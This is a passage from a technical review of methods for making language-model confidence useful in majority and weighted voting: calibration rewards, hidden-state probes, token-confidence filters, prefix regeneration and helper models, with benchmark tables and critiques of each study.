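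Some apparent misconceptions may come from faulty answer keys. On one of Ding's questions, the key was B but all four models answered D. A wrong key would also raise the collision index as a model improves, because the model's samples would converge on the true answer and the grader would mark them all wrong. Althoubi's MATH-500 result is based on only about 20 matched problems, so a few bad keys could affect it.

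Tempting misreadings are another plausible cause of agreement. Bahuguna points out that GPQA's wrong options were designed to be plausible, which should draw errors towards them. The same could happen without options if a problem invites one particular mistake, as in the rectangle example. This would also explain why clustering rises with thinking on, because reasoning would catch random slips and leave the misreadings. Testing this would require sorting wrong traces by type of mistake, with thinking on and off.

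Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes limits how much narrowed exploration during reinforcement learning can explain. Althoubi cites Saha and colleagues (2026), who found that such training reduced the variety of ways a model continues its reasoning. But they studied only correct traces, so they did not measure whether wrong answers converge. Both Qwen3 modes also use the same parameters, so training can explain the difference between them only if it narrowed the thinking mode more.

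Reasoning training also can't be the general explanation for why agreement fails. Althoubi offers the clustering of errors as the mechanism missing from Bahuguna's results, but Bahuguna's two models had no reasoning training, and neither did the models in which Tan and colleagues found self-consistent errors. Reasoning training may strengthen the clustering, but something else must cause it in those models.

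## Can training make confidence informative again?

Training can make a model's confidence much better calibrated, but it has so far done little for weighted votes. In the best result, weighting beat a majority vote by 1.5 percentage points. With other training methods, weighting gained about half a point or lost nearly a full point.

### Rewarding an honest probability

Ordinary RLVR gives no credit for justified doubt. One remedy is to have the model state the probability that its answer is right, and to reward that number as well as the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated probability, the reward is

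y − λ(y − p)²

The squared term is the Brier score, and λ sets its weight. The table gives the reward for several stated probabilities when λ is 1 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated probability | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward | Average right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
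| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The right-or-wrong reward is the same whatever the model states, so it can't teach the model to report 0.6. Under RLCR, 0.6 is the best report. If q is the true chance of being right, the average reward is

q − λ[(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]

Only (p − q)² depends on the stated probability, and it is smallest when p equals q.

The reward still favors answers that are more likely to be right. With λ at 1, an honest report earns q² on average, which is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.16 for one with a 40% chance. A larger λ can remove this incentive. With λ at 2, an honest report on an answer with a 30% chance earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of zero earns 0.

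*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic score for answers to factual questions. The model again does best by reporting its honest probability, but the penalty for extreme overconfidence is larger. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence loses 0.98 under the squared score and 4.61 under the logarithmic one.

### Why honest probabilities can give equal weights

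In an earlier example, some problems allowed two readings, and reading A was right in 60% of them. A model that can't tell which reading the setter intended would learn from RLCR to choose A every time, with a stated confidence of 60%. That confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but on the problems where B is right, every trace would give the same wrong answer with the same weight.

The squared score rewards a model for telling right traces from wrong ones on the same problem, but also for the easier task of recognising hard problems. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its traces for half of the problems and 30% for the rest. Stating 60% everywhere gives an average squared error of 0.24. Stating 90% on the easier problems and 30% on the harder ones lowers it to 0.15, even though every trace for the same problem still gets the same confidence.

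### The margin reward

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, try to widen confidence gaps directly. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin (RLCM), takes confidence from a probe on the model's hidden state. For each trace in training, it works as follows:

1. Cut the trace at several points and, at each cut, make the model answer immediately, four times.
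2. Call a cut promising if at least half of those answers are correct.
3. Have the probe estimate the chance of a correct answer at each cut.
4. Compute the margin, which is the probe's average confidence at promising cuts minus its average at the others. If there are no cuts of one kind, that average counts as zero.
5. Add 0.1 times the margin to the usual reward of 1 for a correct final answer or −1 for a wrong one.

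Suppose a trace starts badly and then recovers. The probe's confidence is 0.3 and 0.5 at two unpromising cuts, then 0.6 and 0.8 at two promising ones. The margin is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the trace's total reward is 1.03.

This margin compares points within one trace, whereas a vote compares separate traces. The link to voting is clearest when a trace is wrong at every cut, because the margin is then minus its average confidence. Such a trace gets a total reward of −1.09 if its average confidence is 0.9, and −1.02 if it is 0.2. Traces that are right at every cut gain from confidence in the same way. GRPO compares rewards among traces for the same problem, so in these cases it favours confident right traces over hesitant ones and penalises confident wrong traces most.

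Such a reward would be risky if the model stated its own confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a confidence of p would earn 0.6p − 0.4p = 0.2p on average, so the model would earn the most by reporting 100%. In RLCM, the confidence comes from a probe, and training pulls the probe's estimates towards the success rates measured at the cuts. The model can influence those estimates only through its hidden states.

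### Votes after training

Wang, Zuo and colleagues used each method to train the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average accuracy over several benchmarks with a limit of 8,000 tokens per trace. The last column shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Source of confidence | Single trace | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Change from weighting | Calibration error |
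|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCM | Probe | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% | +1.5 | 0.091 |
| GRPO | Probe | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% | +0.4 | 0.130 |
| RLCR | Stated | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% | −0.8 | 0.189 |

Their explanation is that a low calibration error over a test set doesn't guarantee that confidence separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The gains partly fit this explanation, since they appeared mainly on AIME and OlympiadBench, where traces disagree more often, and hardly at all on MATH-500.

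The argument is sound, but RLCR is a poor illustration of it here because it was also the worst calibrated of the three. Wang, Zuo and colleagues attribute its loss to stated confidences that cluster at a few values and so give nearly uninformative weights. But nearly equal weights would leave most votes unchanged, so for RLCR to lose 0.8 points, the weights must have varied and favoured wrong answers, at least in this sample.

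RLCR's stated confidences are also unclear. On every benchmark, all of its calibration error came from overconfidence, which implies an average confidence of about 95% on MATH-500 and 94% on GPQA-Diamond. Yet a separate analysis gives an average of 23% and a median of 1%, so the two sets of figures can't both describe the same answers.

RLCM's gain of 1.5 points is the most encouraging result, but three things make it hard to interpret:

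- **The probes had different training.** RLCM's probe learned alongside the model through 600 updates. GRPO's probe came afterwards and learned from eight traces on each of 80 problems. A better probe could explain the larger gain even if RLCM had not changed the model's reasoning.
- **Some of the gain may come from breaking ties.** Outside AIME, the evaluation sampled only four traces per problem. If the votes used those traces, many would have been tied at two to two. Majority voting breaks ties at random, while even slightly informative weights do better than that.
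- **There are no error intervals.** RLCM's majority vote was already 1.4 points more accurate than GRPO's, and chance may account for part of either difference.

A fairer test would give GRPO's probe as much training as RLCM's and report the within-question AUROC of both. It would also help to know which part of RLCM matters. Replacing the margin with a squared error at the same cuts gave almost the same calibration error on AIME 2024 (0.064 versus 0.061) and a higher one on AIME 2025 (0.171 versus 0.123), but this comparison didn't include voting results.

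### Teaching a model to state its hidden confidence

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, also used a probe, but only to prepare training examples. The probe read the hidden state of Qwen3-14B, their main model, just before the final answer. They trained it on factual questions from TriviaQA. They then sampled 20 new traces for each of 15,000 questions and replaced the confidence stated in each trace with the probe's estimate. Another model checked that the wording still suited the new number, and they then fine-tuned the Qwen3-14B base model on 10,000 of these traces.

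The resulting model outputs its confidence in words, so users don't need access to its hidden states. On TriviaQA, its calibration error was 0.024, compared with 0.178 for the original model. On three other sets of factual questions, the average error was 0.113, compared with 0.542.

The improvement in voting was much smaller. These are the results for 16 samples per TriviaQA question:

| Method | Accuracy |
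|---|---|
| Most confident sample | 77.75% |
| Majority vote | 78.59% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 79.05% |
| Oracle | 87.19% |

Confidence weighting gained about half a point over majority voting, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 1.0. This closed about a twentieth of the gap to the oracle. Choosing the most confident sample was worse than ignoring confidence.

The probe has the same weakness. The next table compares its AUROC over all answers with its AUROC among answers to the same question. The last column gives the within-question AUROC of answer frequency, which is the share of samples that give the same answer.

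| Questions | Calibration error | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, same question | Answer frequency, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.014 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| NQ-open | 0.078 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| SimpleQA | 0.075 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |

The probe is almost perfectly calibrated on the first two sets, but using it to rank answers to the same question works only a little better than ranking them by frequency, which a majority vote already does.

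Xi and colleagues reduced calibration error further by labelling each training trace with the probe's average over all 20 traces for its question, so that traces for the same question shared a label. The error fell from 0.024 to 0.012 on TriviaQA and from 0.113 to 0.099 on the other sets. A model that learned these labels perfectly would give all its traces for a question the same weight, so its weighted vote would be a majority vote.

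The original labels already differed from the question's average by only 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because the selection process started with traces nearest the average. This small difference probably contributed to the small gain in the vote. Selecting traces whose scores stand out from others for the same question might teach the model more about which of its answers to trust, though it could also worsen calibration.

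Poor calibration doesn't imply poor ranking. Xi and colleagues applied the TriviaQA probe to MATH-500 without retraining it. Its calibration error was higher than that of the original model's stated confidence (0.398 versus 0.045), but so was its AUROC (0.864 versus 0.638). These AUROCs are computed across different problems, so they don't show that the probe would improve a vote on mathematics.

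### Repairing token probabilities

DeepConf takes its weights from token probabilities, which neither RLCR nor self-distillation targets directly. *Know What You Know* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a training rule that reinforces correct responses more strongly when the model was confident in them. After this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average log-probability per token was −0.080 for correct responses and −0.129 for wrong ones, a gap of about 0.05, compared with 0.011 after ordinary GRPO.

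They tested only the accuracy of single responses. If we used the exponentials of these averages as vote weights, correct responses would count about 1.05 times as much as wrong ones, compared with 1.01 after GRPO. That is far below the 1.29 needed for 28 correct traces to outvote 36 wrong ones. The averages also mix easy and hard problems, so the gap within a problem may be even smaller.

Another method, C²GSPG, trains a confidence score based on average token probability. Wang, Zuo and colleagues found that its scores clustered near the top of the range, with a median of 0.86. They suggest that the predictable tokens late in a long trace dominate the average, which is the same dilution that weakens average confidence in DeepConf.

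### Costs and failures

RLCR adds only one term to the reward, but it may reduce accuracy. In tests by Wang, Zuo and colleagues, a larger weight on the squared error improved calibration but lowered accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, single-trace accuracy fell from 44.8% before training to 37.6% with RLCR, while GRPO and RLCM raised it to nearly 48%. On the five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy differed little between methods, averaging 62.1% for GRPO, 61.8% for RLCM and 61.0% for RLCR.

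RLCR can also fail to change the stated confidence. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with a similar reward for 437 steps. Its average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy during training varied from 69% to 81%. They had done little tuning, so this doesn't show that the method can't work. One possible reason is that the incentive is small. If a model is right 75% of the time, stating 92% instead of 75% lowers its average reward by only 0.03, whereas the reward for a right answer at 92% is 1.84 higher than for a wrong one.

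RLCM preserves accuracy better, but it needs extra answers at every cut during training, and its votes require access to the model's hidden states. Self-distillation doesn't need that access after training, but it requires generating 300,000 traces beforehand. It may also weaken other skills. The fine-tuned model scored 90.4% on MATH-500, compared with 94.4% for the original, though the original's figure may exclude the 30% of its traces without a readable confidence. The fine-tuning started from the base model and used only factual questions, so some loss in mathematics would be unsurprising.

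None of this training has been shown to expose mistakes that a model makes every time. Xi and colleagues tested this by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer in every order, the probe still gave it an average confidence of 0.67, and the other confidence scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. A model trained on the probe's scores therefore can't learn from them to give such answers low confidence.

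## Can another signal overturn a confident wrong majority?

Another signal can overturn some wrong majorities, but probably few of the unanimous ones. Interpreting the same token confidences better mainly helps a model whose confidence was already informative. Regenerating part of each trace usually adds one to three points. A more accurate second model corrects the most errors, but it does about as well answering alone.

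### Learning from the confidence curve

DeepConf reduces a trace's token confidences to one number by a fixed rule, such as the lowest window or the average of the tail. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, let a small neural network learn the rule instead. Their method, NeuralConf, has four steps:

1. Compute the confidence of every token with DeepConf's formula and 20 candidates.
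2. Keep the last 2,048 values, and pad shorter traces to that length.
3. Feed the values to a network trained on traces marked correct or incorrect, which returns a score between 0 and 1.
4. Add up the scores of the traces behind each answer and return the answer with the largest total.

The network receives only the confidence values, not the problem, the text or the answer. Liu and colleagues used 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks and sampled 128 traces per question from the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Mallappa audited. They trained the network on 600 questions per benchmark and tested it on 300 others.

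| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU (science and mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| DeepConf, tail confidence, top 10% | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepConf, tail confidence, top 90% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| NeuralConf | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

NeuralConf scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher than majority voting and 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than the better DeepConf setting. With 300 questions, 0.7 points is about two more correct answers. The researchers repeated the training five times and got similar results, but they used the same test questions each time.

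These weights can fall near zero and almost remove a trace from the vote, whereas raw token confidence has little effect because it is high across traces. The results still barely changed, possibly because the network learned to recognise hard questions. It clearly separated correct from incorrect traces, but Liu and colleagues seem to have measured this across all the test traces together, not among traces for the same question.

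NeuralConf may also have learned to estimate trace length. The NeuralConf paper does not compare the network with a simple token count, which matched or beat confidence in Mallappa's tests of the same reasoning model. Most of the GSM8K traces in those tests were short enough to fit whole in NeuralConf's input.

The NeuralConf experiments also did not include training on one benchmark and testing on another. That test matters because Althoubi's combined formula lost its advantage on new benchmarks. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions with tempting wrong options, NeuralConf did only modestly better than chance with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and much better with a 7-billion-parameter one. The paper reports no voting results for ReClor.

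Running the network takes little compute once the traces exist, but training it requires questions with known answers, as it does for confidence probes. Like any reweighting, it can't help when every trace gives the same wrong answer.

### Splitting the traces into two groups

DistriVoting, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Believe Your Model*, introduced, needs no known answers. It assumes that the confidences for a question form two overlapping normal distributions, a higher one for correct traces and a lower one for incorrect traces:

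1. Compute each trace's average token confidence over its last step, the one that contains the answer.
2. Fit two normal curves to these values and keep the traces that fit the higher curve better.
3. Hold a vote among the discarded traces to choose an answer to reject. If it differs from the leading answer among the kept traces, remove every trace that gives it and fit the curves again.
4. Divide the remaining traces into ten bands by confidence, hold a weighted vote in each band, and then hold a weighted vote among the winners.

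The table gives results with 128 traces per question. The averages cover four mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, weighted by number of questions.

| Method | DeepSeek-8B, average | DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | Qwen3-32B, average | Qwen3-32B, HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.1% | 69.1% | 73.9% | 62.1% |
| Top 50% by confidence, weighted | 74.8% | 73.8% | 75.2% | 64.0% |
| Two-curve filter, weighted | 76.6% | 82.5% | 75.8% | 64.8% |
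| Full DistriVoting | 77.0% | 82.6% | 76.0% | 64.4% |

DistriVoting gained 3.9 points over majority voting for DeepSeek-8B and 2.1 for Qwen3-32B. The two-curve filter alone provides about nine-tenths of both gains.

The study uses the 50% filter to represent DeepConf, and DistriVoting beat that filter by 2.2 and 0.8 points. But DeepConf's own 10% filter, with 512 traces, reached 83.9% on HMMT with DeepSeek-8B, slightly more than DistriVoting's 82.6%. DistriVoting's advantage is that it chooses how many traces to keep for each question. When Yang and colleagues tried keeping every fixed share of traces for Qwen3-8B, the best share ranged from 6% to 96% across the five benchmarks.

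The method always treats the more confident group as the correct one, so it keeps wrong traces when they are confident. Confidence also did little to separate competing answers. On HMMT, the mean confidences of the two most common answers differed by only 0.022, while the model's traces had an average confidence of about 17. Among the traces that the filter kept, confidence had an AUROC of 0.58.

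The rejection step is unlikely to remove a popular wrong answer. It weights the discarded traces by their negative confidence, so the formula, taken literally, tends to remove the answer with the fewest of those traces from the final vote. The step also never rejects the leading answer among the kept traces. On HMMT, it raised the share of correct traces only from 76.7% to 77.4%. On GPQA-Diamond, which has only four options, the share rose from 71.7% to 75.9%.

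DistriVoting isn't trained, so it isn't tied to a training domain, and it helped on science questions as well as mathematics. The main comparisons don't include trace length. Fitting the curves takes less than a millisecond per question, but removing traces can't overturn a unanimous wrong vote.

### Regenerating the end of each trace

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* adds new samples from the same model. The method cuts each trace after 75% of its tokens, has the model rewrite the rest, and checks whether it reaches the same answer. An answer that appears both times gets a weight of 1. If the two answers differ, each gets a smaller weight, one-eighth in the strongest version.

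Suppose five traces attempt the rectangle problem. Three originally answer 275, which is wrong, and two answer 65, which is right.

| Original answer | Regenerated answer | Weight for 275 | Weight for 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 | 275 | 1 | 0 |
| 275 | 65 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 275 | 119 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 65 | 65 | 0 | 1 |
| 65 | 65 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **1.25** | **2.125** |

The original traces favour 275 by three votes to two, but the weighted vote returns 65.

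The researchers tested the method with five open-weight reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, correct answers returned more often than wrong ones. Prefix consistency had the highest within-question AUROC in 15 of them, with values from 0.63 to 0.80. In the other five, its lowest AUROC was 0.54.

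Token confidence was much less reliable. For Ministral3-14B, three scores based on it had AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.42 on all four benchmarks, so wrong traces tended to score higher than correct ones. With a budget of five million tokens per problem, DeepConf's 10% tail filter lowered the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 56.9% with majority voting to 30.4%. The same filter raised Nemotron2-9B's accuracy on HMMT from 48.2% to 56.1%. For both models, prefix consistency ranked correct traces above wrong ones more often than not.

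### The comparison at equal cost

Regenerating the last quarter of a trace takes roughly a quarter as many tokens as writing a new one, so the researchers gave every method the same number of generated tokens. The table shows accuracy with one million tokens per problem. The fourth column gives every original and regenerated answer an equal vote. The last column counts an answer that reappears four times as much as one that appears only once.

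| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | DeepConf, tail weights | Regeneration, equal votes | Regeneration, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 90.1% | 90.5% | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| Nemotron3-30B, FrontierScience | 46.8% | 47.0% | 48.1% | 48.6% |
| Nemotron3-30B, AIME 2025 | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Ministral3-14B, FrontierScience | 14.1% | 13.4% | 16.0% | 17.0% |
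| Ministral3-14B, AIME 2025 | 53.5% | 53.3% | 58.3% | 59.5% |

In five of the six rows, weighting adds 0.5 to 1.2 points to an equal vote over the same answers. For Ministral3-14B, most of the gain comes from the regenerated answers themselves. Regeneration often changes a wrong answer, sometimes to the right one, but usually leaves a correct answer unchanged.

Prefix consistency's reported token savings are more impressive than its gains in accuracy. It reached 99% of the improvement that majority voting eventually provides with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and up to 21 times fewer. But for GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, going from 90% to 99% of that improvement increased majority voting's token use from 107,000 to 2.5 million per problem and added about 1.5 points of accuracy.

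A majority vote that stops sampling once the leading answer is safely ahead also used less compute than prefix consistency for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025 and HMMT. The two methods could be combined, but the researchers left testing that for later.

### Whether a firmly held wrong answer returns

Correct answers returned more often than wrong ones even on problems where a single trace is right less than half the time. For GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, where single-trace accuracy averages 34%, correct answers returned 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%. If a problem had only two possible answers and these return rates, the correct answer could win with just over 25% of the traces.

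That threshold is too optimistic for the hardest problems. As problems get harder, the return rate of correct answers falls while the rate for wrong answers changes much less, so the advantage shrinks on the problems where it would be most useful.

Wrong answers can also recur after regeneration. GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers on AIME 2025 recurred 62% of the time. On FrontierScience, Nemotron2-9B's wrong answers recurred 38% of the time and its correct ones 45%, and prefix consistency saved no tokens. The researchers acknowledge that the method loses its advantage when wrong answers survive regeneration.

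An early misreading is likely to survive the cut. If a trace's first lines contain 3w + 3 = 36, that equation remains, so the new ending will usually arrive at 275 again. Cutting earlier would let the model reinterpret the problem, but it would also take more compute and alter more of the correct traces.

If all the original traces agree on a wrong answer, this method can't overturn it. Each regeneration either repeats the wrong answer, which then gets the full weight, or produces another answer with the same weight as the original. The correct answer can at best tie, and only if every regeneration switches to it. The AUROC figures don't reflect these problems.

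The method also requires a reasoning trace that users can cut and continue. Many commercial systems hide their full reasoning, so users can't apply the method to them.

### More reasoning, programs and a second model

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested methods that can propose an answer absent from the original samples. They used 150 problems from five recent mathematics competitions and three open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. For each problem, they started with a majority vote over 16 traces and then collected eight more attempts from one of these sources:

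- more reasoning by the same model
- Python programs that the same model wrote and a computer executed
- reasoning by one of the other two models, the helper

The new answer replaced the majority answer only if at least five of the eight attempts agreed on it. Thresholds of six, seven and eight were also tested.

The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 traces 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%). In the other 57% of those cases, no way of weighting or filtering the traces could have produced the correct answer.

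More reasoning by the same model changed little. With a threshold of five out of eight new traces, it raised accuracy by 0.7 points and did almost no harm. With a threshold of seven or eight, it never changed an answer. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the new traces repeated the wrong answer 31% of the time, and in most other cases the traces did not agree on an answer.

The next table, partly calculated from their results, shows how many wrong votes were corrected and how many right votes were made wrong per 100 votes. A helper counts as more accurate if it scores higher than the base model when each answers alone.

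| Source of the new answer | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 2.8 corrected, 0.7 spoiled | 2.6, 0 | 2.5, 0 | 1.7, 0 |
| More accurate helper | 9.0, 0.4 | 5.3, 0.2 | 3.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.2 |
| Less accurate helper | 1.2, 2.4 | 0.9, 1.6 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |

Programs had the best balance of corrections to harm. Requiring six matching outputs instead of five removed all the observed harm and lost few corrections. The evidence is limited at the strictest threshold, where programs changed the vote on only eight different problems and more accurate helpers changed it on only five.

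Executing the programs seems to matter. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B, running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, although the changes came from only five problems. When the model instead predicted the output of the same programs, its predictions never overturned a vote. A program can search thousands of cases without error, but running it doesn't correct the model's misreading of a problem. If the model misreads the rectangle problem and writes 36 into the program, the program will correctly compute 275 from that input.

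### The helper on its own

At thresholds of five to seven, a more accurate helper corrected more errors than programs did, but its users could also drop the weaker model and rely on the helper alone. Ma and Zhang compared the combined method with a vote among the helper's traces alone, using either the same eight traces or 16. The combined results below use a threshold of five, which did best for these three pairs.

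| Base model and helper | Base alone, 16 traces | Combined, 24 traces | Helper alone, 8 traces | Helper alone, 16 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B and GPT-OSS-20B | 69.6% | 76.7% | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B and Qwen3-30B | 69.6% | 83.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B | 81.3% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 84.2% |

Adding Qwen3-30B raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy by 14 points, but a plain vote over Qwen3-30B's eight traces was slightly more accurate and needed none of DeepSeek-8B's 16 traces. Only the last pair was more accurate than a vote over its helper's eight traces. Its lead was 2.0 points, with an interval of −0.4 to 4.7, so it may be due to chance. Equal numbers of traces don't mean equal computation, since the models differ in size and in how much text they generate.

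### Unanimous wrong votes

Ma and Zhang don't report separate results for votes in which all 16 traces agreed on a wrong answer. More reasoning by the same model should almost never correct such a vote. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer the other 10%. The chance that all 16 traces give the wrong answer is about 19%, and the chance that at least five of the next eight traces are right is about 1 in 2,300.

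Programs and helpers could correct a unanimous error because neither has to choose among the original answers. The programs take eight more generations and up to a minute each to run, and many produce no usable answer. When the original vote was wrong, 29% of the sets of eight programs had fewer than five usable outputs.

Using a helper requires eight more traces from another model. The helper solves the problem itself, so it can supply the missing answer, unlike the second-model probe that Tan and colleagues used to detect errors. But it can also make the same mistake. In 17% of the cases where the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight traces from a more accurate helper gave the same wrong answer.
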